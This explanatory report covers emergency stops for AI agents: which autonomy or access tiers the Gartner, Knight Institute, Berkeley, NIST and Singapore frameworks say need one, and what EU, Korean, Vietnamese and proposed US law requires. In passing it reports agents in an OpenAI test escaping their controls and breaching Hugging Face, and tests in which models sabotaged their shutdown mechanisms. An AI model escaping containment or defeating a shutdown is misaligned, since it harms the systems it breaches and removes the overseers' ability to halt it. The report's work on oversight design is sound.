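# Emergency stop requirements for AI agents: which tiers need one, and whether read-only agents can be exempt

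## What is an emergency stop, and how are AI agents sorted into tiers?

An emergency stop for an AI agent is a way to halt it immediately that the agent cannot control. Journalists, legislators and software vendors usually call it a "kill switch". An AI agent is a language model joined to software that lets it pursue a task over several steps, using tools, files or accounts. For example, an agent might go through a week of customer emails, look up the orders and send replies. This definition excludes a chatbot that answers one question and waits for the next. Some of the agents companies run only summarise documents, while others move money, and rule-makers disagree about which of them need a stop. Which AI agents should be required to have an emergency stop, and what property of an agent should decide it? Can an agent that only reads, or only gives advice, safely go without one?

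### The parts of an agent

*Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026), a survey of the research, found no standard definition of "agent". Even the large developers differ, with OpenAI emphasizing independence from the user and Anthropic emphasizing the model's direction of its own steps and tools. There is less disagreement about an agent's parts. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with five other national cyber agencies, lists them as the model itself, external tools, external data sources, memory and planning workflows.

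A language model on its own only turns text into more text. Controlling software, which engineers often call a harness, sends the model a task and a list of available tools. The model returns text that names a tool and the inputs for it, for example a mailbox search tool and an invoice number to look for. The software runs the tool, adds the result to the text and sends it all back to the model. This loop repeats until the model returns a final answer or the software stops it.

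Tools that touch a company's systems need credentials, the secret keys or tokens that prove to a mail server or database who is making a request. Each credential can carry read permission, which lets its holder fetch data, and write permission, which lets its holder change or delete data or send something. A read-only agent has no write permission in the systems it connects to. Those systems check the agent's credentials and enforce the limit, whatever text the model produces. Forbidding the agent to send email in its instructions does not guarantee that it won't.

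Both read and write permissions can be too broad. The Australian Signals Directorate and its co-authors give as examples a calendar bot that can see everyone's meetings when it needs only the requester's, and an email assistant with write access to any inbox.

### Five ways to intervene

Suppose a firm's accounts office runs an agent that chases unpaid invoices. Each morning it goes through the ledger, emails a reminder from the accounts mailbox for every overdue invoice, and marks the entry "reminded". It usually sends about ten emails a morning. One Monday the bank's payments file fails to load, so the ledger shows 400 settled invoices as unpaid. At 9:00 the agent starts emailing customers who owe nothing, at a rate of three a minute, and by 9:20 it has sent 60 emails.

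An emergency stop lets the office manager end the run through a control that does not pass through the model. The sixty-first email is not sent, but the first sixty stay in customers' inboxes, the ledger stays wrong, and the agent's place in its list is lost. TechTarget, a publisher for IT professionals, describes a "hard stop" of this kind, which cuts network connections, ends the running processes and cancels the agent's keys at the same time. It places the mechanism outside the model's reasoning loop, and so does *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), whose principle of interruptibility requires that the agent cannot tamper with the controls. If the stop were sent as a message, the model would process it like any other text, with no assurance about what it would produce next. *The Law of Stop* (2026) lists several places where the stop can be applied,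 each with a different effect.

*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) formally defines a pause as saving the agent's current state σ, waiting until a condition φ becomes true, and then continuing from σ. An optional time limit τ can also end the wait. For the invoice agent, φ might be that the bookkeeper has reloaded the payments file, so the agent continues with a corrected ledger. But if τ is set to an hour and the bookkeeper hasn't reloaded the file by then, the agent resumes at 10:20 with the ledger still wrong. After an emergency stop, the agent stays stopped until someone deliberately restarts it.

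A rollback reverses an agent's effects but doesn't stop the agent. If the IT department restores Friday night's copy of the ledger, the sixty false marks disappear, but the emails remain because no command reliably recalls a message from another company's mail server. Unless someone has halted the agent first, it keeps adding false marks to the restored ledger. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* accordingly makes whoever controls the agent's environment responsible for reversing its effects where necessary, as well as halting it.

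Withdrawing an agent's credentials removes the access it needs to act. If IT cancels the token for the accounts mailbox, the agent keeps running and writes the next reminder, but the mail server rejects it. If the agent also has a separate key to the ledger that nobody cancels, it may keep marking customers as reminded when no reminder was sent. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a proposal for legal controls on agents, treats revocation as a "legal kill switch" that also disables the credentials of any sub-agents further down the chain. Revocation isn't immediate, though, because the other party's system doesn't turn the agent away until the revocation reaches it.

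A circuit breaker stops an agent automatically, without a person's involvement, when a measured quantity passes a set limit. TechTarget gives spending limits and rate limits as typical triggers. With a limit of 30 emails an hour, the breaker would fire at 9:10, when the agent tried to send its thirty-first, perhaps before anyone in the office had noticed a problem. If the bank's file had lost only 15 payments, the morning's total would have been about 25 emails and the breaker would not have fired, because it measures only the number of emails and not whether they are correct.

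Commercial products bundle these together. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes an "Agent Kill Switch" from MuleSoft, a Salesforce company, that lets an operator halt a single request, a session, an agent or a company's entire account, and then blocks the credentials the agent needs. A buyer can't tell from the term "kill switch" alone which of these things a product does.

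### Stop latency

How much an emergency stop prevents depends on when it takes effect. Stop latency is the time from the start of a harm to the moment the agent can do no more, and it has three parts:

stop latency = detection + decision + halting

In the invoice case, the harm starts at 9:00. A customer telephones at 9:14, so detection takes 14 minutes. The bookkeeper checks the ledger, and the manager decides to stop the agent five minutes later, at 9:19. The control takes another minute to work, by which time 60 emails have gone out in 20 minutes. A switch that worked in one second would have spared about three customers, while an alert at 9:02, triggered by the unusual length of the list, would have spared 36.

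TechTarget asks for halting within fractions of a second. That makes sense for an agent that trades or deletes files, but such an agent can also do damage while nobody is watching. This seems to have happened in July 2026, when agents in an OpenAI test escaped their controls and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Axios reports that under OpenAI's new procedures, automated monitoring alerts staff, who must pause the activity unless they identify a false alarm within 30 minutes. OpenAI also says that its present monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. If that estimate is right, better detection would have gained far more time than any improvement to the emergency stop. Goryachev (2026), in *The AI Kill Switch Is Still a Human With 30 Minutes*, cautions that the 30 minutes are for verifying an alert. OpenAI has not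 published how long it takes to get from the first alert to a stopped agent.

### Three meanings of "capability tier"

A rule that requires an emergency stop for only some agents has to sort them, and "capability tiers" can be based on any of three properties. The first is the model's ability, as measured by benchmarks or expert tests. The second is the agent's autonomy level, meaning how far it may act without a person approving each step. The third is its scope of access, meaning the data, systems and permissions it can reach, regardless of its autonomy level.

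An agent can easily rank high on one of these measures and low on another. If one of the strongest models on the market can only summarise a single file for the person who uploaded it, a rule based on model ability puts that agent in the top tier, and a rule based on permissions puts it in the bottom one. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) describes an agent that can call only a calculator but runs all day in the background, unsupervised, so it has a high autonomy level and almost no reach. In the table below, a third, invented agent combines a modest model with wide access.

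| Agent | Ability of the model | Autonomy level | Scope of access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading model that summarises one file on request | High | Low | One file |
| Calculator agent running unsupervised | Any | High | One tool |
| Modest model that tidies a file server nightly from an administrator's account | Low | High | Nearly everything the firm stores |

Most people would worry first about the agent in the bottom row, even though it has the weakest model. A stronger model can do more with the same permissions, but model ability alone does not determine what an agent can do.

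### Gartner's four levels

In May, the business and technology research firm Gartner (2026) published a scheme that sorts a company's AI agents by what they are allowed to do.

| Level | What the agent may do | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Observe | Read from defined data sources and show its output only to the user who asked | Ask, and read the answer |
| 2. Advise | Read, and produce recommendations, drafts or proposed actions, with no write access to any system | Review all outputs and carry out any action by hand |
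| 3. Act with approval | Write data, send communications or change configurations | Explicitly approve every action before it happens |
| 4. Act autonomously | Act independently within defined guardrails | Review exceptions, audit logs and overall results |

The observe level requires more than read-only access. The agent must also draw on defined sources, and its output must be visible only to the requesting user. An agent that can read anything on the open web does not qualify, because its sources are undefined. An agent whose summaries appear on a shared dashboard does not qualify either, even if it cannot alter any records. Gartner's definition does not limit the amount or sensitivity of the data, so a firm could define its complete personnel database as the source and the agent would still count as an observe agent.

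The line between the observe and advise levels is harder to enforce. Agents at both levels are read-only, and they differ in how people use their output. Gartner lists document summaries and code explanation under observe, and email drafts, code generation and decision support under advise, on the ground that advice can anchor a person's judgment. Automation bias is the usual name for the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. But a user can move the same software from observe to advise by asking for a summary of a contract and then asking whether to sign it. The agent's permissions don't change, so an administrator who looks only at its credentials won't see the shift.

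The invoice agent can be built at any of the four levels. As the accounts office built it, it is an autonomous agent. If a clerk has to approve each reminder and ledger entry first, it is an act-with-approval agent. If it only drafts reminders, and the clerk sends them from her own mailbox and updates the ledger herself, it is an advise agent. If it only lists overdue invoices for the clerk who asked, it is an observe agent. The model can be the same at every level, and the agent always reads the firm's whole ledger.

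That last detail is why Gartner wants two assessments. In CIO's *Many autonomous agents doomed by governance failures* (2026), Shiva Varma, the Gartner analyst responsible for the scheme, said, "Autonomy level and scope must be assessed independently." He uses autonomy level to mean the ability to act, and scope to mean the breadth of data, systems and permissions within reach. Risk rises when either one expands. He added that the four levels grade only autonomy, because access controls scale separately. This is not quite true of the bottom level, where the conditions on sources and on who sees the output concern reach and have little to do with freedom to act. Still, you can tell little from the level number alone about how much an agent can see, and Gartner bases its recommended controls on that number, from usage logging at the bottom level to circuit breakers at the top.

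### The Knight Institute's five levels

In an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, Feng and colleagues propose a different set of levels, based on autonomy. They define autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without user involvement. They name the levels after the user's role, which from least to most autonomous is operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. To show that a developer can choose the level freely, they take one request, for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022, and vary only the user's role while keeping the model, tools and computer the same.

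At level 1 the user is the operator. She plans the research and opens the browser herself, and the agent suggests search terms or summarises a report when she asks. At level 2 the user and agent plan and divide the work together, and she can take over the agent's share at any time. At level 3 the agent leads and consults her about direction and sources. She can pause it and request changes but may be unable to take control. At level 4 she is an approver, and the agent turns to her only when it needs a password, cannot get past a failure, or needs her consent for an action.

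At level 5, the user is an observer. The agent plans, searches, runs its analysis and writes the report without her. She can watch the activity logs but cannot change the agent's course. Her only control, according to *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, is an emergency off-switch that shuts down all of the agent's activity. Others who adopt the scale may omit the switch. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) uses the five levels to rate agents that companies build in-house, but its one-line summary of level 5 mentions only the user's ability to monitor.

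The Knight Institute's levels do not correspond to Gartner's. The example agent can run code and write documents even at level 1, so a low level on the Knight scale does not mean read-only. The unsupervised calculator agent would rank at or near the top of the Knight scale, even though it doesn't change anyone's records. The term "approver" is also misleading, because Gartner's act-with-approval agent needs consent for every action, whereas an agent at the Knight Institute's level 4 takes most of its actions without asking and would be an autonomous agent on Gartner's scale.

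The term most likely to mislead is "observe". Gartner uses it for agents with the least freedom, while the Knight Institute uses "observer" for the user, normally a human, who watches an agent with the most freedom. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) uses the word differently again. Its lowest level, "observe only", rules out even analysis, so an agent that summarises documents, which Gartner would place at observe, belongs one level up. If a company policy exempted "observer-level agents" from having an emergency stop, a reader who had learned the Knight scale would take it to exempt the agents for which an emergency stop is the only control left.

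## Which tiers do voluntary frameworks say need an emergency stop?

A research firm, a university centre, two government agencies and two software vendors have published voluntary advice on controlling AI agents. Their advice differs on which agents need an emergency stop.

### What Gartner recommends at each level

Gartner recommends a set of controls for each of its four levels. For observe agents, Shiva Varma lists scoped data access, user authentication, usage logging, and basic functional and security testing, none of which would halt an agent partway through a run. He wants these controls to stay "lightweight and targeted" because the main risks are exposed data and inaccurate output. If the invoice agent only lists overdue invoices, the accounts office would restrict it to the ledger, make the clerk log in, record her queries and check that the lists are right.

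Advise agents need all of that, plus tests for accuracy and hallucination (presenting invented things as fact), field-specific quality checks, and training for users in how far to rely on the output. These controls would have done little about the missing payments file, because the agent read the ledger correctly and the ledger was wrong. At this level, a clerk protects the customers by questioning why there are 400 drafts and not sending them.

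For act-with-approval agents, Gartner wants strong security testing, clear approval workflows with audit trails, and incident response procedures written for the particular agent, which set out who does what when something goes wrong. Most firms would probably include switching the agent off, but Gartner doesn't say what the procedures should contain. The clerk can already block any email or ledger entry by refusing to approve it. Varma warns that this protection can weaken under time pressure or approval fatigue. A clerk who has clicked "approve" ten times a morning for a year may well keep clicking on the Monday when there are 400 reminders.

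Gartner lists a control that halts the agent only for autonomous agents (level 4), where it calls for "circuit breakers that halt agent operation on threshold violations". The other controls at this level are continuous monitoring, enforced guardrails, rapid rollback and clear ownership. The circuit breakers are automatic, and Gartner doesn't mention a control that a person can operate. A firm could implement everything on the level 4 list and still give the office manager no way to stop a run if the failure stayed under the breaker's threshold.

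Gartner doesn't state an exemption for the lower three levels. Varma describes what governance should focus on at each level, and he doesn't list what a firm may leave out. For example, he doesn't mention installing security updates at any level, but that doesn't mean agents can go without them.

Vendors who retell the scheme cause some of the confusion. In *AI Agent Governance in 2026*, SoluLab, which builds AI agents for businesses, adds a "kill-switch requirement" column to a table of Gartner's levels. It rates the requirement low for observe agents, low to moderate for advise agents, moderate for act-with-approval agents and high for autonomous agents. Gartner's release has no such column, so the ratings should be treated as SoluLab's own unless they turn up in Gartner's fuller research. SoluLab also credits Gartner with advising that a specific person have standing authority to deactivate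 an autonomous agent, but Gartner asks only for clear ownership of the agent's behaviour in the release.

SoluLab's version doesn't exempt any tier either. It describes ending the session, which is still a stop, as "usually sufficient" for an observe agent. For an advise agent, it suggests withdrawing the drafts from view. Stopping the agent alone would leave a bad draft on someone's screen.

### The argument for proportionate control

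Varma argues for graded controls because companies treat every agent as either locked down or fully trusted. Applying the controls meant for autonomous agents to simple ones slows projects down and drives staff to "shadow development", building tools that nobody has approved. The IT department may not know these tools exist and so be unable to halt them, which means excessive control can leave a firm less safe. An autonomous agent with only the controls meant for a simple one can act faster than people can review what it does. The invoice agent sent an email every 20 seconds, too fast for anyone in the office to check each one against the bank's records.

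Reviewers' time is also limited. *How much guardrail does your AI agent need?*, by the business AI software vendor DataRobot, points out that every policy check uses time, computing resources or human attention. Putting several approval gates on a low-risk summarising agent would use that attention on risks the agent doesn't create.

The evidence for the argument is thin. Gartner forecasts that by 2027, 40% of enterprises will demote or decommission autonomous agents because of governance gaps they find only after an incident, but the release doesn't explain how Gartner arrived at this. ITPro's *'One-size-fits-all' agent governance sets enterprises up to fail* words the forecast more firmly, saying governance failures "are set to lead to" this result. The forecast also covers only autonomous agents, so it doesn't support the claim that strict controls on simple agents drive staff to unapproved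 tools. Gartner gives no figure for that claim.

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), written by Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) for organisations that deploy agents, describes how the pharmaceutical company MSD grades its controls. MSD, which has 75,000 employees, sorts its agents into five levels of agency, taking into account their permissions, the data they can reach and how closely people oversee them. Agents at the lower levels go through a lightweight approval process, those in the middle go through an AI impact assessment, and those at the top may need an architecture review and testing. MSD is also building software that enforces policy while agents run, and will not enable the higher levels of autonomy until it is in place. The case study shows that a large firm can run a graded system, but it doesn't compare MSD's incidents or delays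 with those of a firm that treats all agents alike.

Another of IMDA's cases suggests that an agent may not fit into a single tier. Dayos, a business automation company, uses one agent for its internal IT requests. The company scored each type of request by how bad a mistake would be, whether it could be undone, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent handles about 60% of requests without an engineer, including password resets and requests for access. For another 30%, it diagnoses the problem and proposes a fix, but an engineer must approve it. It doesn't handle the remaining 10%, such as security changes. Because Dayos doesn't use a separate agent for each type of request, a rule that required a stop only for autonomous agents would have to classify this one by the most autonomy it ever has.

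Dayos treats everything in the largest group as fully reversible and reviews a sample of those decisions every two weeks. Treating access requests as fully reversible seems too generous. If the agent opens a confidential folder to the wrong person, the company can revoke the access, but it can't undo what the person has already read.

The case for proportion is strongest for approvals and reviews, since they slow down every use of an agent. An emergency stop has to be built and tested, but a clerk who asks for a summary never notices it unless someone uses it. It is therefore possible to agree with Varma about lightweight controls and still want a stop for observe agents. DataRobot takes roughly this position. Agents with read-only access to approved or low-sensitivity data need only its baseline checks, on what goes into the agent, what it retrieves and what it finally produces. But before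 any agent goes into production, DataRobot wants a record of who can restrict its permissions or suspend it. (By a "hard stop" DataRobot means something else, a fixed rule outside the model that blocks a particular action, such as a payment over a limit.)

DataRobot also differs from Gartner in how it treats sensitive data. It would move an observe agent with access to the personnel database up to its middle tier, with tighter permissions and detailed tracing, even though the agent can't change any records.

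### Stops that depend on what has gone wrong

Government guidance in the United States and Singapore describes the events that should lead someone to halt any kind of system, rather than specifying which tiers need an emergency stop.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes an AI Risk Management Framework and an online playbook of suggestions for carrying it out. Manage 2.4, in the playbook's section on responding to risks, calls for mechanisms and assigned responsibilities to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" AI systems whose performance or results are inconsistent with their intended use. Superseding a system means bypassing it, perhaps by switching to a backup. The accounts office could do that by going back to a spreadsheet and sending its reminders by hand.

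NIST gives several situations in which this may be necessary:

- the system has reached the end of its life;
- its risks exceed what the organisation will tolerate;
- the organisation can't reduce the risks adequately, or can't do so within the law and accepted norms;
- monitoring has picked up an approaching risk that nobody can deal with in time.

None of these conditions depends on whether the system can write data. An observe agent that began showing salaries to the wrong employees could meet the second condition as easily as an agent that deleted files. NIST sets no tiers and doesn't mention read-only systems. It suggests that organisations give more oversight and resources to the systems where they can tolerate the least risk. That affects how much effort goes into a control, but it doesn't exempt any class of systems.

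Still, NIST describes something looser than an emergency stop. It recommends setting thresholds for deactivating a system, having backups to keep the business running, preserving evidence, analysing the cause, and setting criteria for putting the system back into use. It sets no time limit and doesn't require the mechanism to be outside the system's own control. A firm could follow Manage 2.4 with a procedure that took all day, by which time the invoice agent would have emailed all 400 customers. NIST also says the playbook is voluntary and organisations can use as many or as few of its suggestions as they like, so a company could skip this one for its read-only agents without breaking any rule. NIST is now updating the framework and will revise the playbook afterwards.

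Singapore's guidance is specifically about agents. According to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*, it is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do. It applies to any organisation that deploys agents in Singapore, including those that buy them. IMDA published a revised version in May 2026 after feedback from more than 60 companies.

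IMDA advises organisations to design ways of taking agents offline when they malfunction. It also grades the response by how serious the alert is, so the same agent might get different responses at different times. A minor alert can wait for a scheduled review, while a more serious one may mean halting the agent until a person has looked at it. For a catastrophic malfunction or a compromised agent, IMDA suggests considering termination, with a fallback to take over the work.

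Unlike NIST, IMDA discusses read-only access, which it treats as one factor in an agent's risk. It notes that an agent with read-only access to a database can't affect it. But it counts access to sensitive data and access to external systems as separate factors, so a read-only agent can still be high-risk on both. One of its examples is a software engineering agent that can search and read any file to diagnose a fault, but can't change anything or reach outside systems. IMDA treats that agent as having a narrow range of actions and considerable autonomy, and doesn't say that operators can go without a way to take it offline.

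For real-time intervention, IMDA says to stop the workflow and escalate to a human supervisor when a potential failure appears. Its main example is an agent attempting unauthorised access, which a read-only agent could do by trying to open a file it has no permission to see.

The case studies also show that an automatic stop can suit an agent that mainly reads and drafts. Cyber Sierra, a compliance software company, has an agent that searches old questionnaires and policy documents to answer new security questionnaires. A language model checks whether the answer addresses the question and matches the evidence, and a second check calculates scores for similarity and relevance. The agent then revises its answer, and the software ends the run if the answer hasn't passed both checks after three rounds. This circuit breaker is based on the quality of the work, while the one in the invoice example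 only counted emails. It is only as reliable as its checks, and the language model can make mistakes.

Tencent's coding assistant, also in IMDA's collection, requires approval for some kinds of reading but not others. By default, it can read files and list directories without asking, but it needs a person's approval to make a network request, even to fetch a web page. An administrator who counted fetching a page as reading would set the approval rule differently.

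### The Berkeley profile

In February 2026, the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity at the University of California, Berkeley, published a risk management profile that extends NIST's framework to AI agents. PPC Land's *UC Berkeley unveils framework as AI agents threaten to outrun oversight* (2026) describes the profile's scale, which runs from L0, where a person has direct control, to L5, where the agent is fully autonomous and the user only observes. It reports that systems at L4 and L5 need emergency shutdown capabilities, comprehensive activity logs and role-based permissions.

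That would make L4 the lowest tier with a required stop. But PPC Land's account of the more detailed shutdown guidance mentions no level. Under that guidance, organisations should connect their real-time monitoring to an automatic shutdown that triggers when an agent reaches systems or data outside its authorised scope or crosses a risk threshold. Depending on the severity, they may shut down the whole agent or restrict only some of its capabilities and access. They should keep a manual shutdown as a last resort, prevent agents from getting around it, and investigate the cause before reactivating anything. The profile comes from a university centre, so these are only recommendations, although PPC Land often writes that the profile "mandates" or "requires" them.

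Which reading a firm adopts matters for read-only agents. PPC Land's account doesn't discuss them as a group, and the Berkeley scale measures autonomy, not write access. On the narrow reading, an agent that reads documents overnight without supervision would need a stop, while an agent that can delete any file but waits for a person's instruction each time might not. On the broader reading, both would need one, and the read-only agent could trigger its own shutdown by opening a folder it shouldn't.

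Stanford Law School's *Kill Switches Don’t Work If the Agent Writes the Policy* (2026) sharply criticises the profile. One objection is to the profile's checkpoints, which call in a person after an agent has run unsupervised for a set time, made a set number of requests to other software, or gone outside its defined scope. The paper gives the example of an agent that researches and drafts a report in one continuous run, in which it searches, weighs the results, fetches data, passes the formatting to another agent and revises the text. By the time the agent reaches a checkpoint, it has already made the decisions that matter. The paper calls such checkpoints retrospective and instead proposes a gate, which requires a person to authorise specified sensitive actions before the agent takes them.

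The criticism is fair for actions before the checkpoint, but a checkpoint does hold back the ones after it. If a person has to review the agent's activity after 50 requests, the agent can't make the fifty-first until they have done so. The profile also seems to include more advance control than the criticism suggests. According to PPC Land, it calls for checking an agent's plan before the agent carries it out, and for human approval of any external communication.

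A gate is also less useful for a read-only agent than for one that makes payments, because it singles out sensitive actions such as payments, deletions and emails, and a read-only agent takes none of these. A firm could gate reading instead, and IMDA gives the example of an agent that can list files but needs approval to open each one. That might work for a few files, but with thousands it would produce the approval fatigue that Varma warns about, and the firm would have to rely on halting the agent once something looked wrong.

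The other objection, from Stanford Law School, is that the profile recommends shutdown without explaining how the mechanism would survive an agent that works around it. Stanford notes that the profile itself cites tests in which models sabotaged their shutdown mechanisms 79 times out of 100. Stanford doesn't name the models or describe the tests, so the figure shouldn't be taken as a rate for agents in ordinary use. It also objects that the profile treats shutdown as stopping a single agent, because any agents that were already given tasks and access keys by that agent would keep running.

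Its alternative, drawn from its author's own catalogue of 48 controls, combines an immediate stop that saves the agent's state, a way to reverse the agent's changes and isolate it, protection for messages between agents, and limits on how often the agent can act and how much it can spend. Most of these controls would matter far more for an autonomous agent than for one that summarises a file on request. Delegated tasks can still be a problem at lower tiers, because an agent with no write access to a firm's records may be able to call another agent that has it.

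### The frameworks compared

| Framework | Sorts agents by | Lowest tier with a stop | Read-only agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gartner | Autonomy level | Level 4, automatic only | At levels 1 and 2; no stop named and no exemption stated |
| SoluLab's version of Gartner | Autonomy level | Observe, by ending the session | Low or low-to-moderate requirement |
| DataRobot | Data, permissions and consequences | Baseline; someone must be able to suspend every agent | Lightest checks, if the data is approved or low-sensitivity |
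| Berkeley profile, as PPC Land describes it | Autonomy level | L4, though the detailed guidance names no level | Not discussed as a group |
| NIST | No tiers | Any AI system, depending on the event | Not mentioned |
| IMDA | Risk factors, with no fixed tiers | Any agent, depending on the alert | Less risk to the database; sensitive data and outside access count separately |

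## Which AI systems does the law require to be stoppable?

Companies are free to ignore all of that advice, and few laws require AI systems to be stoppable. For *The Law of Stop*, Oren Perez, a law professor at Bar-Ilan University in Israel, examined forty instruments that govern AI and found a binding stop requirement in seven. Only three of the seven, from the EU, South Korea and Vietnam, provide for halting a running system.

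### How Perez counted

Perez looked for national, regional and international instruments whose main purpose is to govern AI systems or services, and added technical standards and companies' own safety policies. He left out laws on older activities that now involve AI, and laws that ban a particular kind of output. His total therefore omits a Texas law requiring the state to suspend or restrict unsafe automated vehicles, and his list can't be used to determine whether a driverless lorry needs a stop.

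He counted a provision if it gave a public authority the power to order a halt, required a private party to carry one out, or made the ability to halt part of the system's design. He also recorded what the halt would affect: the running system, a service or its use, a product's place on the market, or a decision to develop or release a model. He didn't count measures against a single user, because the system keeps running for everyone else.

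Four of the seven laws act on a service or its use. China's 2023 rules on generative AI, for example, let regulators suspend a service if the provider refuses to correct violations. California's AI Transparency Act has a much narrower trigger. If a business licenses an AI system and alters it so that it can no longer attach the required disclosure of where its content came from, the provider must revoke the licence within 96 hours and the business must stop using the system, but other licensees can continue. This requirement has little to do with emergencies, so counting the Act among the seven is generous.

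The remaining 33 instruments either don't mention halting or mention it without legal force. They include NIST's Manage 2.4 and the safety policies of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Those policies commit the companies to delaying or withholding models in some circumstances but don't provide for halting a model that customers are already using. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require developers to report critical safety incidents, including some in which a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, but neither law gives anyone the authority to interrupt the model.

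Thirteen of the 40 are state laws on companion chatbots. All thirteen deal with users in distress, but none requires the operator to end a conversation. Counting them as one would raise the share from seven of 40, less than a fifth, to seven of 28, a quarter. There would still be only three laws that apply to a running system.

### The EU's "stop" button

Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers systems the Act classes as high-risk. Under paragraph 4(e), the people who oversee such a system must be able to interrupt it through "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings it to a halt in a safe state. A safe state is one in which the halted system does no further harm, including harm caused by the halt. *The Law of Stop* points out that the Act neither defines the term nor explains how to reach such a state. How to reach one isn't obvious even for the invoice agent. If it is stopped after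 sending an email but before marking the ledger, the customer may get a second reminder when it restarts.

The Act divides responsibility for the stop between the provider and the deployer. The provider, usually the company that develops the system and sells it under its own name, has to build the stop and describe the oversight measures in the instructions. The deployer, the organisation that uses the system, assigns the people who may operate the stop. Article 26(5) also requires the deployer to suspend use of the system if it has reason to think the system presents a risk, and to inform the provider or distributor and the national authority.

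Suppose a recruitment agency buys an AI agent that ranks job applicants. The vendor must supply the agent with a stop button, and the agency must put someone in charge who can use it. If that person notices that the agent ranks nearly everyone over fifty at the bottom, she can halt the run at once. Whether or not she does, the agency must then stop using the agent and report the problem.

No public authority can operate the stop. A national regulator can order a company to correct, withdraw or recall a system, and a recall can include disabling it for existing users, but the company may have up to fifteen working days to comply. The European Commission has a similar power over general-purpose models, the large models on which many products run. It can fine a provider that disobeys up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers might keep a dangerous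 product off the market, but they are too slow to interrupt an agent mid-task.

Another weakness, Perez argues, is that the law can move the duty to build the stop to a party less able to stop the system. A company that puts its own name on someone else's high-risk system, or substantially modifies it, becomes the provider and takes on that duty. The original developer, which may still be running the underlying model, then has to give the new provider only cooperation, information and reasonable technical access. This is a serious problem if stopping the system means halting the model. It matters less for an agent, because a company that runs the agent's controlling software can end that process and cancel its credentials without the developer's help.

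### High risk depends on use

The Act classes a system as high-risk mainly by what people use it for. Annex III lists high-risk uses, including selecting job applicants, judging creditworthiness, marking exams and deciding who qualifies for public benefits. Many systems with these uses only produce a score or ranking that a person acts on. Article 6(3) excludes some systems that do narrow or preparatory tasks, but not those that profile people.

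The recruitment agency's agent may therefore need a stop even if it has read-only access to the applications and shows its ranking only to the recruiter who asked. The invoice agent almost certainly doesn't need one under the Act, because chasing business debts isn't on the list, even though it sends emails and changes records with nobody watching. On Gartner's scale, the invoice agent is at level 4 and the recruitment agent at level 2, or perhaps level 1. Article 14 requires oversight in proportion to a system's autonomy, but only if the system's use makes it high-risk.

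No company has to comply with these duties yet. The EU postponed them in a package of amendments known as the Digital Omnibus, which took effect on 27 July 2026. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law. Under Article 111(2), the duties apply to a system already on the market or in use before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A recruitment agency that starts using a ranking agent in December 2026 may therefore never need a stop for it under the Act, unless the agent's design changes significantly after the relevant date.

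### Korea and Vietnam

Under Article 60 of South Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization, the head of any central government agency can require a developer, provider or user to activate an "emergency shutdown" to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies. The recipient must comply unless it has good cause not to. But the Act doesn't require anyone to build the shutdown function in advance, though the science minister may recommend it. A company that hasn't built one would presumably have good cause not to comply.

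The country's newer AI law, in force since January 2026, requires companies to monitor and respond to safety accidents. After an investigation, the minister can order them to end violations. Perez notes that the law contains no power to halt a running system, and that it mentions the older law's emergency shutdown only to fund research into how such a shutdown might work.

Vietnam's AI law, in force since March 2026, assigns responsibilities more clearly. After a serious incident, Article 12 requires developers and providers to fix, suspend or recall the system and notify the authorities. The authorities can also require a suspension or recall. Systems already in use have a year to comply, or eighteen months in healthcare, education and finance. During that time, the authorities can ask for a system to be suspended if they find it risks serious harm.

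The stop provisions in Korea and Vietnam don't depend on whether a system can change data. A read-only agent that gave a hospital dangerous dosage advice could fall under both. If the agent leaked the hospital's patient records instead, it probably couldn't trigger Korea's shutdown, which requires a threat to life or body. Vietnam might treat the leak as a serious incident.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

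No US law gives the government the power to halt a running AI system. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would create that power. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the bill in the U.S. House of Representatives as H.R. 9917 on 23 July 2026, according to the House record. The sponsor's text, dated ten days earlier, sorts systems by how much they cost and how much money their owners make from them.

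A system qualifies if it meets all of the following conditions. The computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at US cloud prices. The company operates the system, or something that incorporates it, and offers it to outsiders through a programming interface or hosted service. The company and its affiliates earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. A start-up that trained a model with $300 million of computing power and earned $200 million from it would not be covered, even if the model was very dangerous.

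The figures could change, because the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), acting through the federal cybersecurity agency CISA, would have to update both definitions within 90 days of enactment and every year after that. It would have to consider national security, the burden on small businesses, the systems' capabilities and how companies deploy them.

DHS would require each covered company to keep the technical ability to do four things:

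- stop inference, which is the running of a trained model to produce output;
- end users' access to the system;
- suspend an account, user or pattern of use that risks a serious incident, or that breaks the law or the terms of service;
- shut the system down.

Suppose the invoice agent runs on a covered company's model. Stopping inference would halt the agent along with every other customer's agents. Suspending the firm's account would affect only that firm, so it is the closest of the four to the control the office manager needs. But the model company, not the office manager, holds that control, and it has no reason to suspect that 60 polite payment reminders are a mistake.

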